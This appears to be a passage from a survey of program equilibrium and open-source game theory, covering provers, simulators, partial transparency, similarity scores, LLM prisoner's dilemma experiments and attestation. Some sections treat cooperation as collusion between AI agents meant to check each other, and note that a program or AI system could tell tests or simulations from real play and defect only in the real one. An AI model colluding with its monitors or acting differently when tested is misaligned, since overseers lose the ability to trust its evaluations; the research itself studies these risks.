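A trivial rewrite of one program is enough to stop the two from cooperating. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a copy-checker defects against a version of itself with one extra comment, and that a version in C++ defects against one in Python. If the program can be written in ten equally good ways and each player picks one at random, they cooperate one time in ten and their average payoff is 0.2. A programmer can add a list of other acceptable texts, but has to think of each one beforehand.

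### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program whose choice depends on what the other program does, not on how that program is written. This program, called a *prover* here, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof must be in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs.

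No program can exploit a prover whose proof system proves only true statements, because the prover cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. It defects against a program that always defects, since there is no proof that such a program cooperates.

Two provers cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This outcome is harder to see because each program seems to wait for the other to move first, which suggests that both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two provers would do, and all of them answered wrongly at first.

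The proof uses Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. This is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to prove such a conditional about any statement, including false ones. For two provers, S is the statement that both cooperate.

1. Suppose that S is provable. Then there is a proof that each program cooperates with the other.
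2. Each program searches for exactly such a proof, so each finds one and cooperates.
3. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. This follows from the texts of the programs, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.
5. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The argument does not work for mutual defection, because a prover responds only to a proof of cooperation. It also does not require the two programs to have the same text, so it still holds if a prover is rewritten or translated into another programming language.

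Barasz and colleagues note that two provers that use different formal systems can still cooperate if the systems share a suitable common core. This can be true even of systems that contradict each other, such as one that assumes arithmetic is consistent and one that assumes it is not. However, a prover that relied on an inconsistent system would cooperate even with programs that defect, because such a system can prove anything.

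Proof length is a more serious limit, since a real program must eventually stop searching. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two provers that search proofs of up to k characters cooperate if k is large enough and defect if k is too small to complete any proof, so each player's payoff jumps from 0 to 2 somewhere in between. The provers must also be able to prove things about each other's programs. According to Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, this may be difficult or impossible if the other program is a large neural network.

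A prover also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues designed a variant called PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against programs that always cooperate, but still cooperates with provers and with copies of itself.

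### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can also run the other program to see what it does. The obvious version passes its own text to the other program as input and copies the result. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and none finishes.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two of these *simulators* play each other, the simulations nest until one cooperates immediately. Each program above it then copies that action, so both players' programs always cooperate. With ε at 0.05, a run has 20 levels on average, and fewer than one in a hundred goes beyond 100 levels. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

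It's easy to check that nobody gains by submitting something else. Suppose the other program cooperates with probability p whenever it runs. The simulator then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so the other player earns

3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is less than 2/3, the other program's average payoff rises with p and reaches its maximum of 2 when that program always cooperates, but if ε is more than 2/3, it does better by defecting. Against a program that always defects, a simulator loses ε on average. Halving ε halves this loss but doubles the average number of levels of simulation, and the blog post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times as a weakness of the approach.

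The table compares the average payoffs of the three programs when ε is 0.05 and the prover can search for long enough.

| | Exact copy | Rewritten copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-checker | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Prover | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Simulator | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.05 |

Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that provers and simulators also cooperate with each other. If the simulator can be proved to cooperate, then the prover cooperates, and so the simulator does too. As before, it follows by Löb's theorem that both cooperate. Two developers who want their programs to cooperate therefore don't have to choose the same method, as long as neither chooses the copy-checker, which defects against both provers and simulators.

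Adding a third player can make the simulations go on forever. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new ones. When ε is 0.05, that average is 1.9, so the tenth level down has about 600 simulations.

Simulating one randomly chosen player avoids this growth but can make it impossible to tell whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which everyone gets 6 if all three players cooperate, but Player 2 or Player 3 can get 11 by defecting alone. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. To leave Player 2 worse off for defecting, Player 3 must also defect while Player 1 takes from Player 2, which reduces Player 2's payoff to 5. But if Player 2's program defects in a simulation, Player 1's program cannot determine whether Player 2 defected first or was punishing Player 3.

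Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to work out how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have taken place, and then simulates everyone in the earlier rounds. The simulations always end, and the programs can support any outcome in which each player gets more than the minimum she can guarantee herself. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based programs can support everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. So with three or more players, the programs may need a common signal as well as access to each other's code.

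### Eight programs and their equilibria

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game in which players choose from a fixed set of eight programs, with the payoffs used here. In that game, mutual cooperation represents collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other.

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
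| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the other program would do against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the other program would do against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates if the other program would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the other program would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if it would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
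| DupocBot | The prover: defects unless it finds a proof that the other program cooperates |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects |

There are 36 possible pairs, counting each program's pairing with itself, and the outcomes for 34 of them are proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but the checking does not depend on who wrote them. A reader still has to judge whether ten basic definitions describe the programs and the proof system correctly. Some outcomes hold for every limit on proof length, while others hold only when the limit is large enough, and the proofs do not calculate how large.

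Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks more trusting than the prover, because Löb's theorem now leads to defection. What happens when CupodBot meets the prover was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system. The two programs are mirror images, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof about one gives an equally long proof about the other. They must therefore take opposite actions. Since the prover can't be exploited, it must defect while CupodBot cooperates.

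Duclaux and colleagues then used separate software to find every equilibrium among the eight programs, including those in which players choose at random. These equilibria fall into three families.

- In the first family the players always cooperate and earn 2 each. Both may submit the prover, or they may mix it with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, but each must submit the prover with probability at least 1/9. One such mixture is CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and the prover with probability 1/3. DefectBot would earn 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the prover, which averages 2, so switching to it gains nothing. With any less of the prover in this mixture, DefectBot would pay.
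- The second family has a single equilibrium, in which each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both programs cooperate with probability 11/18, and each player averages 1.5.
- In the third family the players always defect and earn 0.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs that meet at random and spread if they earn more than average, to see which equilibrium a population might reach. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. This is only weak evidence about real agents, because each population began as a random mixture of eight programs that researchers had picked.

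The two undecided pairs are the prover against DBot and the prover against EBot. DBot checks what the prover would do against DefectBot. The prover would defect, because its search for a proof of cooperation would fail, so DBot cooperates with it. To cooperate in return, the prover has to prove that DBot cooperates, which means proving that its own search against DefectBot fails. The search does fail, but nobody knows whether a proof of this fits within the search's length limit.

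When a search for a proof fails, that failure is not guaranteed to have a proof within the same limit. For example, a program might search for a proof that it will defect, cooperate if it finds one, and defect if it doesn't. The search cannot succeed, since the program would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So the search fails and the program defects. If the failure of a search always had a proof within the same limit, the program would have found a proof that it defects, which is a contradiction.

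If the prover did find the proof about DBot, the formal system could also prove, in about n characters, that none of its proofs of up to n characters leads to a contradiction. Whether it can do this is an open question in logic. For their main results, Duclaux and colleagues assume that the prover finds no such proof and defects in both pairs. If it does find the proofs, both pairs cooperate. Two more families of equilibria then appear, both with partial cooperation, which brings the total to five, and 959 of 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. The main conclusion changes little under either assumption.

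### What the players still have to know

The programs need no beliefs about each other's beliefs, because Löb's theorem gives the prover a finite proof instead of an endless chain of "it knows that I know".

Players who submit provers don't need much confidence in each other either. Suppose the other player submits a prover with probability s and DefectBot otherwise. A player who submits a prover earns 2s on average, and one who submits DefectBot earns 0, so the prover is better for any s above zero. In the email game with a loss of 2, a player needed to be two-thirds confident in the other.

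The comparison changes if some programs treat provers worse than defectors. Duclaux and colleagues include one, DupocTrollBot, that cooperates with every program except the prover. If the other player submits a prover with probability s, DupocTrollBot with probability t and DefectBot otherwise, then DefectBot earns 3t, and the prover does better only if s is more than 1.5t. When they added this program and a similar one aimed at CupodBot, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%.

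The theory still takes four things to be common knowledge among the players.

1. The payoffs. None of the programs above refers to them, but the players rely on them when they choose a program. If defecting against a cooperator paid 5 instead of 3, DefectBot would average 2.5 against a simulator with ε at 0.5, and cooperating with that simulator would no longer be the best response.

2. The set of programs that players may submit. An equilibrium among eight programs may disappear when someone adds a ninth. The programs must also be certain to finish, which Tennenholtz ensured by allowing no loops. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* allows general programs instead and reduces a player's payoff as her program uses more computing time.

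3. The exact reading. Each program receives the whole text of the program it faces, without errors, and both players know this. An AI agent that can only ask another agent questions, or knows only which company built it, has much less to go on.

4. The faithful execution. The text that the other program reads is the text that runs, and it runs the same way in a simulation as in the real game. A program that could tell the two apart could cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game, and earn 3 from a simulator every time. Similarly, if Player 1 could overrule her program after Player 2's program had read it, she would do better to defect, and a Player 2 who expected this would defect too.

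## Programs that can check each other only in part

An AI agent can rarely read all of another agent's code, so it has to rely on partial checks. Such a check can mistakenly accept a *lookalike*, a program that resembles a cooperative one but defects, or reject a program that would have cooperated.

### A check that makes mistakes

Suppose both players in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma submit the same honest program, which checks the other player's program and cooperates if that program passes. The check detects a lookalike with probability q and wrongly rejects an honest program with probability f.

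Two honest programs each cooperate with probability 1 − f. Since cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3, each player earns 3(1 − f) − (1 − f), or 2(1 − f), on average. A player who submits a lookalike pays nothing and gains 3 whenever the check misses it, so she earns 3(1 − q). Switching to the lookalike does not pay if

2(1 − f) ≥ 3(1 − q), or q ≥ (1 + 2f)/3.

Without false alarms, the check has to catch only one lookalike in three. If f is 0.1, it has to catch two in five.

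Cooperation can survive some errors. If f rises from 0 to 0.1, the average payoff of two honest programs falls from 2 to 1.8, and they remain in equilibrium as long as q is at least 0.4. The prediction changes abruptly only at that limit. At a q of 0.39, the lookalike earns 1.83, which is more than 1.8, so the honest programs are no longer in equilibrium.

When L exceeds M, small errors do more damage in the email game than they do here, partly because players in the email game choose after seeing their messages. Here they choose programs beforehand, and a program that accepts its opponent then cooperates, even though defecting would by then give a higher payoff. So each player compares average payoffs across all possible check results. With a perfect check, the honest program gets 2 and the alternative gets 0, and small errors cannot reverse that order.

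The checks also do not form a chain like the messages in the email game, because each check examines a program, and that program stays the same regardless of the result of its own check.

A player still has to consider which program the other will submit. If he submits the honest program with probability s and the lookalike otherwise, the honest program is her better choice when

s ≥ (1 − q) / (2(q − f)).

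When f is 0.1, she needs about 6% confidence in him if q is 0.9, but 62.5% if q is 0.5. With exact reading, any confidence above zero was enough.

### Acting on a belief about the other program

Duclaux and colleagues propose a general model called *partial transparency*, which includes checks that return only "pass" or "fail" as a special case. Instead of the other program's text, each program receives a belief, which assigns a probability to every program the other player might have submitted. A fixed rule determines which belief each program produces. If the belief always puts all its probability on the actual program, the programs read each other exactly. If every program produces the same belief, the players learn nothing and the game is the ordinary one.

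A program goes through the candidates one by one, works out whether it would cooperate with each, and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches its *caution* level.

For example, suppose a belief gives probability 0.6 to the prover, 0.25 to CooperateBot and 0.15 to DefectBot. A prover adapted to this setting would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities add up to 0.85. It therefore cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9. No program could exploit the original prover, but DefectBot can exploit the adapted one whenever DefectBot produces such a belief.

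### Deviations that leave no trace

Some evidence about a program reveals nothing about what the program will do. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program she submits, any belief it receives and any action she wants, some other program would take that action and give the other player the same evidence.

They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game, leaving aside random choices. Partial transparency therefore changes nothing, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players still defect.

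To prove this, suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium. Player 1 could replace hers with a program that looks the same to Player 2 but defects given the belief it receives. Player 2's program gets the same evidence as before, so it still cooperates, and Player 1 earns 3 instead of 2. The original two programs were therefore not in equilibrium.

The argument applies to each player separately. If only Player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma can deviate undetected, she still defects in every equilibrium of this kind. Player 2 then defects too, because he would otherwise earn −1.

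The amount of evidence matters less than what it is about. A signal might rule out most possible programs and still be useless if, in every situation, some of the remaining programs would cooperate and others would defect. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the principle in employment economics that a new signal can improve a worker's contract only if it adds information about what the worker did.

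The number of programs also limits how common undetectable deviations can be, because such deviations require every group of programs that look alike to contain at least as many programs as there are actions. With eight programs and two actions, a player can have undetectable deviations only if her programs produce at most four different beliefs.

Testing is a practical example of a partial check, because a player who sees how a program behaves on some inputs cannot be certain how it will behave on others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter defection only if the program cannot distinguish test inputs from those in the real encounter. They note that evaluators of AI systems face the same problem when a system can recognise that it is being tested.

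### How much transparency cooperation needs

The theorem doesn't determine how much cooperation to expect between the extremes of no evidence and exact reading. Duclaux and colleagues studied this range in an experiment with adapted versions of their eight programs and two kinds of evidence. With behavioural signals, two programs look alike if they act the same way against most of the eight. With textual signals, they look alike if a few edits would turn the structure of one into that of the other. In both cases, the belief gives more probability to programs closer to the actual one.

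To compare the two kinds, they measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes on average. Eight equally likely programs represent 3 bits of uncertainty. A signal with a transparency of 0.48 removes 1.44 of those bits on average, leaving about as much uncertainty as three equally likely programs would.

Duclaux and colleagues raised transparency in steps of 0.01 and calculated all the equilibria at each step. The table gives the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

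| Caution | Behavioural signals | Textual signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, both players defect in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycle and cooperate about a fifth of the time. Programs with a caution of 1 require certainty, so they cooperate only if they can identify each other exactly.

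The jumps occur because a program's action depends on whether its total reaches its caution level, so a very small change in a belief can switch the action. Averaged over the six caution levels, cooperation rises in six smaller steps. A real population of agents with different caution levels might therefore show a more gradual change than any row of the table does.

Since mutual cooperation again stands for collusion, the experiment suggests that developers could prevent collusion by limiting what the agents can learn about each other. But the developers would need to know how cautious the agents are, because a level of transparency that prevents collusion at a caution of 0.8 might allow it at 0.7.

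The exact thresholds mean little outside this small library. In each run, all eight programs had the same caution level, and both players saw each other through the same rule. The thresholds also depend on the assumption, described in the previous section, that the prover cannot find certain proofs within its length limit. If it can find them, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in some low-transparency ranges, with gaps in between.

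Adding a program that could identify its opponent from its exact belief might allow cooperation well below these thresholds. Each of the eight programs produces a different belief, so a program that knew the rule could do this even at low transparency. None of the eight does, because they only add up probabilities.

Duclaux and colleagues assume that the set of possible programs is common knowledge. Their equilibria also depend on both players knowing the rule that turns programs into beliefs. Real agents may not know the set or the rule.

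### When a player is unsure what the other can see

The simple check with error rates q and f can also be used to model players who are unsure about the rule. Suppose there are no false alarms, and Player 2's check either catches 90% of lookalikes or doesn't work and accepts everything. If Player 1 thinks the check works with probability v, she expects it to catch a lookalike with probability 0.9v. Her doubt therefore has the same effect as a lower q. Cooperation requires this probability to be at least 1/3, so v must be at least about 0.37, which means cooperation is possible even if she thinks the check probably doesn't work.

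Doubts about each other's information can do more damage. Suppose that in rare cases one player learns that the other's check has failed, and so submits a lookalike. A player who thinks he may be facing her might do the same, and so might a player who thinks her opponent has this worry. This is the same chain of reasoning as in the email game, applied to the choice of programs instead of actions.

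Whether the chain unravels cooperation depends on which program is risk-dominant. The honest program is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to submit either program if q is at least (1 + f)/2, which is 0.55 when f is 0.1. Kajii and Morris's result implies that cooperation survives any small doubt of this kind if players choose between these two programs and q is above 0.55. If q is between 0.4 and 0.55, cooperation is an equilibrium when both players know the error rates, but a rare exception and a suitable pattern of private signals can eliminate it.

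So a check that is just good enough when everyone knows how good it is may not be good enough in practice. An agent that wants to rely on a check should leave a margin, which in this case is 15 percentage points.

### Cooperating with similar programs

An agent may learn only how much another agent resembles it. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study players whose programs each receive a single number measuring how different the two programs are. The number might come from a mediator, or from knowing that the same code produced both programs.

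In the main example, each player chooses a threshold. Her program receives a number equal to the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and it cooperates if that number is no higher than her threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the distance is zero, so the number never exceeds 1 and both programs always cooperate.

Suppose Player 1 lowers her threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The distance is now 0.1, which also raises the number that Player 2's program receives. Player 1's program cooperates with probability 0.8, and Player 2's with probability 0.9. She earns 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, less than the 2 she earned before. His probability of cooperating falls by one percentage point for every two points that hers falls. With these payoffs, she would gain only if hers fell by more than three points for each point that his fell.

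Each program receives its own noise and has no access to the other's. This uncertainty does no harm because both programs follow fixed rules. But the players have to settle on the same threshold. After Player 1's change, Player 2 earns only 1.5.

The shape of the noise matters more than its size. The example works for noise spread evenly over a range of any width, provided that the thresholds match the width. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so no threshold guarantees cooperation between copies. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that, with normal noise, the programs can cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium if a player's cooperation is worth only twice what she gives up by cooperating. When it is worth three times what she gives up, as it is here, the same calculation allows each program to cooperate about 96% of the time. Higher thresholds fail because the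 other program then hardly reacts to a large reduction in cooperation.

If the measure of difference is suitably chosen, programs that see only that one number can support every outcome they could support by reading each other exactly. The proof uses a measure that is 0 if both players submit the expected programs and 1 otherwise, which amounts to having a third party run a copy-checker and report the result. If the measure gives the same value for all programs, only the equilibria of the ordinary game remain.

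With more natural measures, the best equilibrium in symmetric games like the prisoner's dilemma is unique and gives both players the same payoff, provided the measure meets certain conditions. This rules out the unequal outcomes that exact reading allows, so the players have less to agree on beforehand.

Agents may nevertheless fail to learn the cooperative equilibrium. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of programs to respond to each other and found that those that started at random generally ended up defecting. Programs that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

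### Language models that receive similarity scores

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so in 70% of its answers, but it never cooperated at 100%. Each result is based on only ten answers.

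In the threshold example, a player who submits a less cooperative program changes the number that the other program receives, but here the score is fixed before the models choose, so defecting does not change it. A model has a selfish reason to cooperate only if it treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar model will choose. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is sound. Many of the models' written explanations used it, and they cited the model's own payoff far more often than the total for both players.

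Kundu and colleagues describe the reasoning with b, the probability that the other player will copy any change one makes. With the payoffs used here, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting expects 3(1 − b) instead of 2, so she should keep cooperating if b is at least 1/3. This threshold equals the lowest useful q for a check without false alarms, because b and q both measure how likely a defector is to lose the other side's cooperation. In the version of the dilemma that Kundu and colleagues tested, b must exceed 1/2 for cooperation to be the better choice.

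A score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence of how the other player will act. In a further test, Kundu and colleagues told five models that some scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised that the scores were meaningless, but at a score of 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

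The outcome also depended on how similarity was measured. When the researchers based the similarity score on how often two models gave the same answers to a very difficult exam, the models almost always defected. When the models read each other's answers and explanations on the same exam and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and achieved about 62% of the possible gain from cooperating.

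These models can cooperate without common knowledge of each other's programs, and even without accurate information. Predicting that they will fail to cooperate because they can't verify each other would be wrong for several of them, but predicting that they will cooperate would be just as fragile, because the result depends on the model, the wording and the source of the score. Kundu and colleagues expect that future models may examine such scores more critically.

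### Paying to simulate the other agent

Checking another agent often takes resources, and the agent being checked may not know whether anyone is checking. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analyse games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do.

In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses all her savings and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble would probably defect, so Alice declines.

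Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI before deciding. In one equilibrium, Bobble makes its AI defect 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the AI. Simulating spares her a 7% risk of losing $100,000, which is worth exactly the $7,000 she pays. Defecting earns Bobble $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

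When simulation is cheaper, Alice simulates just as often, but Bobble defects less. At a cost of $3,500, she still simulates with probability 5/6, because that probability keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but Bobble defects only 3.5% of the time. As the cost rises, Bobble defects more often, until at $20,000 Alice gains nothing on average. Above that, simulation is never worth the price and cooperation disappears. The prediction changes gradually over a wide range of costs and then fails, much as it does when a check is unreliable.

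Bobble doesn't need to know whether Alice is simulating it in a particular case, but its choice depends heavily on how often it thinks she does. If it put the probability at 0.8 instead of 5/6, it would expect $30,000 from defecting and would defect every time. Alice and Bobble can also remain in the original equilibrium, in which Alice expects Bobble to defect and walks away without simulating.

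Kovařík and colleagues prove that if a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation makes an equilibrium possible that is better for both players, provided that simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. Simulation would not remove the obstacle in the prisoner's dilemma, because under their assumptions the player who simulates always takes her best action afterwards, which is to defect.

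Simulation can make both players worse off. In another of their examples, two people could start a successful business together, and one of them would then choose a password to protect the profits. If the other could easily simulate that choice, he would take the money. The one choosing the password expects this and refuses to start the business, so both would be better off if simulation were too difficult to use.

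An agent that makes random choices may also be impossible to predict exactly. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies a simulator who can learn the other player's probabilities but not the result of a particular draw. This is neither strictly better nor strictly worse for the players as a whole than exact prediction.

The savings example shows how it can be worse. Alice would accept an AI that defects with any probability below 20%. If Bobble expects her to run the simulation, it would choose a probability just below 20%, so she would gain almost nothing and have no reason to pay for the simulation. The paper finds that this weaker kind of simulation can help if the simulator has options besides full trust and no trust. For example, if Alice could invest only part of her savings, Bobble might have a reason to make its AI more reliable.

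All these results assume the faithful execution described in the previous section. Kovařík and colleagues expect that this may be harder to ensure as AI agents become more capable. They also mention an earlier model by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass in which each player has some chance of seeing the other change plans. This model resembles free but unreliable simulation and is close to the check with a catch probability of q.

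### Disclosing information on a condition

Agents may also need to verify private facts about each other's situation. Suppose A and B dispute a resource worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 20. B wins with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. A knows only that B is weak with probability 0.6.

A strong B expects 50 from fighting, and a weak B expects 10. If A offers 50, B always accepts and A keeps 50. If A offers 10, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, so A averages 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10, or 58. A therefore offers 10, and they fight 40% of the time.

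A strong B could try to avoid the fight by revealing its strength, but the details it reveals might help A win. If they reduced B's chance of winning to 0.5, B would expect only 30 from a fight. A would then need to offer no more than 30, so B does better to say nothing.

Programs that read each other can avoid this problem. B's program can be written to disclose B's strength only if A's program is bound to offer 55 to a strong B. A's average payoff then rises from 58 to 72, a strong B gets 55 instead of 50, and they never fight. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have extended the theory of program equilibrium to programs that disclose private information under conditions like this one.

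The arrangement depends on how well B can check A's program. If B discloses its strength, it gets 55 when A's program is bound and 30 when it is not. B could get 50 by fighting, so it should disclose only if it is at least 80% sure that A's program is bound (0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 50).

B could also use cryptography. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a scheme in which one party commits irrevocably to secret information and can then prove statements about it without revealing the rest. If B could prove that it is strong without giving away details, A would offer it 50 and B would not have to trust A's program. But the proof covers only the information B committed to, so someone would still have to establish that this information describes B's real forces.

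### What attestation can establish

A deployed AI model raises the same problem, because the program that one party inspects may not be the program that runs. *Remote attestation* is a way to check whether the two match. A processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can compare this fingerprint with that of a known file. Some processors that run AI models can produce these signed reports, which may cover the hardware, the code and the model's weights file.

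If two agents attest to the same weights and code, each has strong evidence that the other is running the same model, and a party that holds its own copy can test that model. But a fingerprint is as sensitive to trivial changes as the copy-checker, so a different fingerprint does not show whether the model's behaviour has changed a little or a lot.

A model's identity also does not determine how it will behave. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents based on language models are exact copies only if they share the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Even then they may receive different information during a task.

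The prompt is particularly important to check. Cooper and colleagues suggest that when people direct language models to act for them, the prompts can be treated as the programs. On that view, an attestation that covers the weights but not the prompt would identify the machine that runs the program but reveal nothing about the program. If for every possible action there is a prompt that produces it, the player who writes the prompt can deviate undetectably, and by the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues the attestation does nothing to support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

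Including the prompt in the report would close that gap, but the other side would still have to predict what the model does with it. For a large neural network, that usually means testing. Attestation can ensure that the tested model is the one the agent is running, but whether the tests are good enough depends on how often they catch a defector, how often they reject an honest agent, and whether the agents know these rates for each other's tests.

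## A commitment that the other side sees with some error

An agent can also commit first and let the other side respond. For example, a negotiating agent might lock in its final offer before talks begin. This looks easier than program equilibrium because only one side has to read the other. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) asked whether committing first still helps if the other side sees the commitment with a small error.

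### Bagwell's game

A leader chooses S or C, and a follower then chooses S or C. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower wants to match the leader. The leader gets 1 more from C than from S whatever the follower does, so if they chose simultaneously, both would play C and she would get 4. If he sees her choice exactly before he replies, he matches it, so she gets 5 from S and 4 from C, and she plays S. Economists call this the *Stackelberg outcome*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed such commitments between competing firms in 1934.

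Now suppose that the follower sees the wrong letter with probability e = 0.01, and leave random choices aside.

1. If he expects her to play S for certain, he treats an observed C as an error and plays S whatever he sees.
2. She then gains by switching to C, because he still plays S and she gets 6 instead of 5. There is therefore no equilibrium in which she always plays S.
3. If he expects her to play C for certain, he treats an observed S as an error and plays C whatever he sees.
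4. Switching to S would then give her 3 instead of 4, so she keeps playing C.

In the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those without random choices), both players play C and the leader gets 4. The argument works for any e above zero, so her payoff drops from 5 to 4 even if the follower makes only one error in a million.

As in the email game, a very small incentive causes a large loss. If the leader always plays S, a follower who believes every signal gets 1 instead of 2 when the signal is wrong, which lowers his average payoff by 0.01. To avoid that loss, he ignores his signals, and the leader's payoff falls by 1.

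The kind of error matters more than its frequency. Suppose the follower sometimes misses C when the leader plays it, but never sees C when she hasn't. He can then trust any C he sees, so he answers it with C. Playing S gives her 5, and playing C gives her 6 if he misses it and 4 if he doesn't, so she keeps to S as long as he catches at least half of all breaches. A commitment can therefore survive many missed breaches, but even very rare false alarms eliminate the pure equilibrium in which she plays S. False alarms did less harm to the programs that check each other, partly because a program gained by defecting after one, whereas the follower in Bagwell's game lowers his own payoff by responding to one.

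### An equilibrium close to the commitment

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed equilibria, in which some choices are random. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the error is small.

In this equilibrium the leader plays S with probability 1 − e, or 99% of the time. A follower who sees S plays S. If he sees C, either she played S and he saw it wrongly, with probability 0.99 × 0.01, or she played C and he saw it correctly, with probability 0.01 × 0.99. These are equally likely, so S and C both give him 2.5 on average and he is willing to choose at random. He answers an observed C with S with probability

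(1 − 4e) / (2 − 4e),

which is about 0.49. If the leader plays S, he replies with S 99.5% of the time and she averages 3 + 2 × 0.995, or 4.99. If she plays C, he replies with S 49.5% of the time and she averages 4 + 2 × 0.495, also 4.99. So she is willing to choose at random too.

In this equilibrium her payoff falls gradually as the error rate rises, to 4.875 at 10% and 4.5 at 25%. Above 25%, C gives her a higher payoff even if the follower believes every signal, so the equilibrium disappears and her payoff drops to 4.

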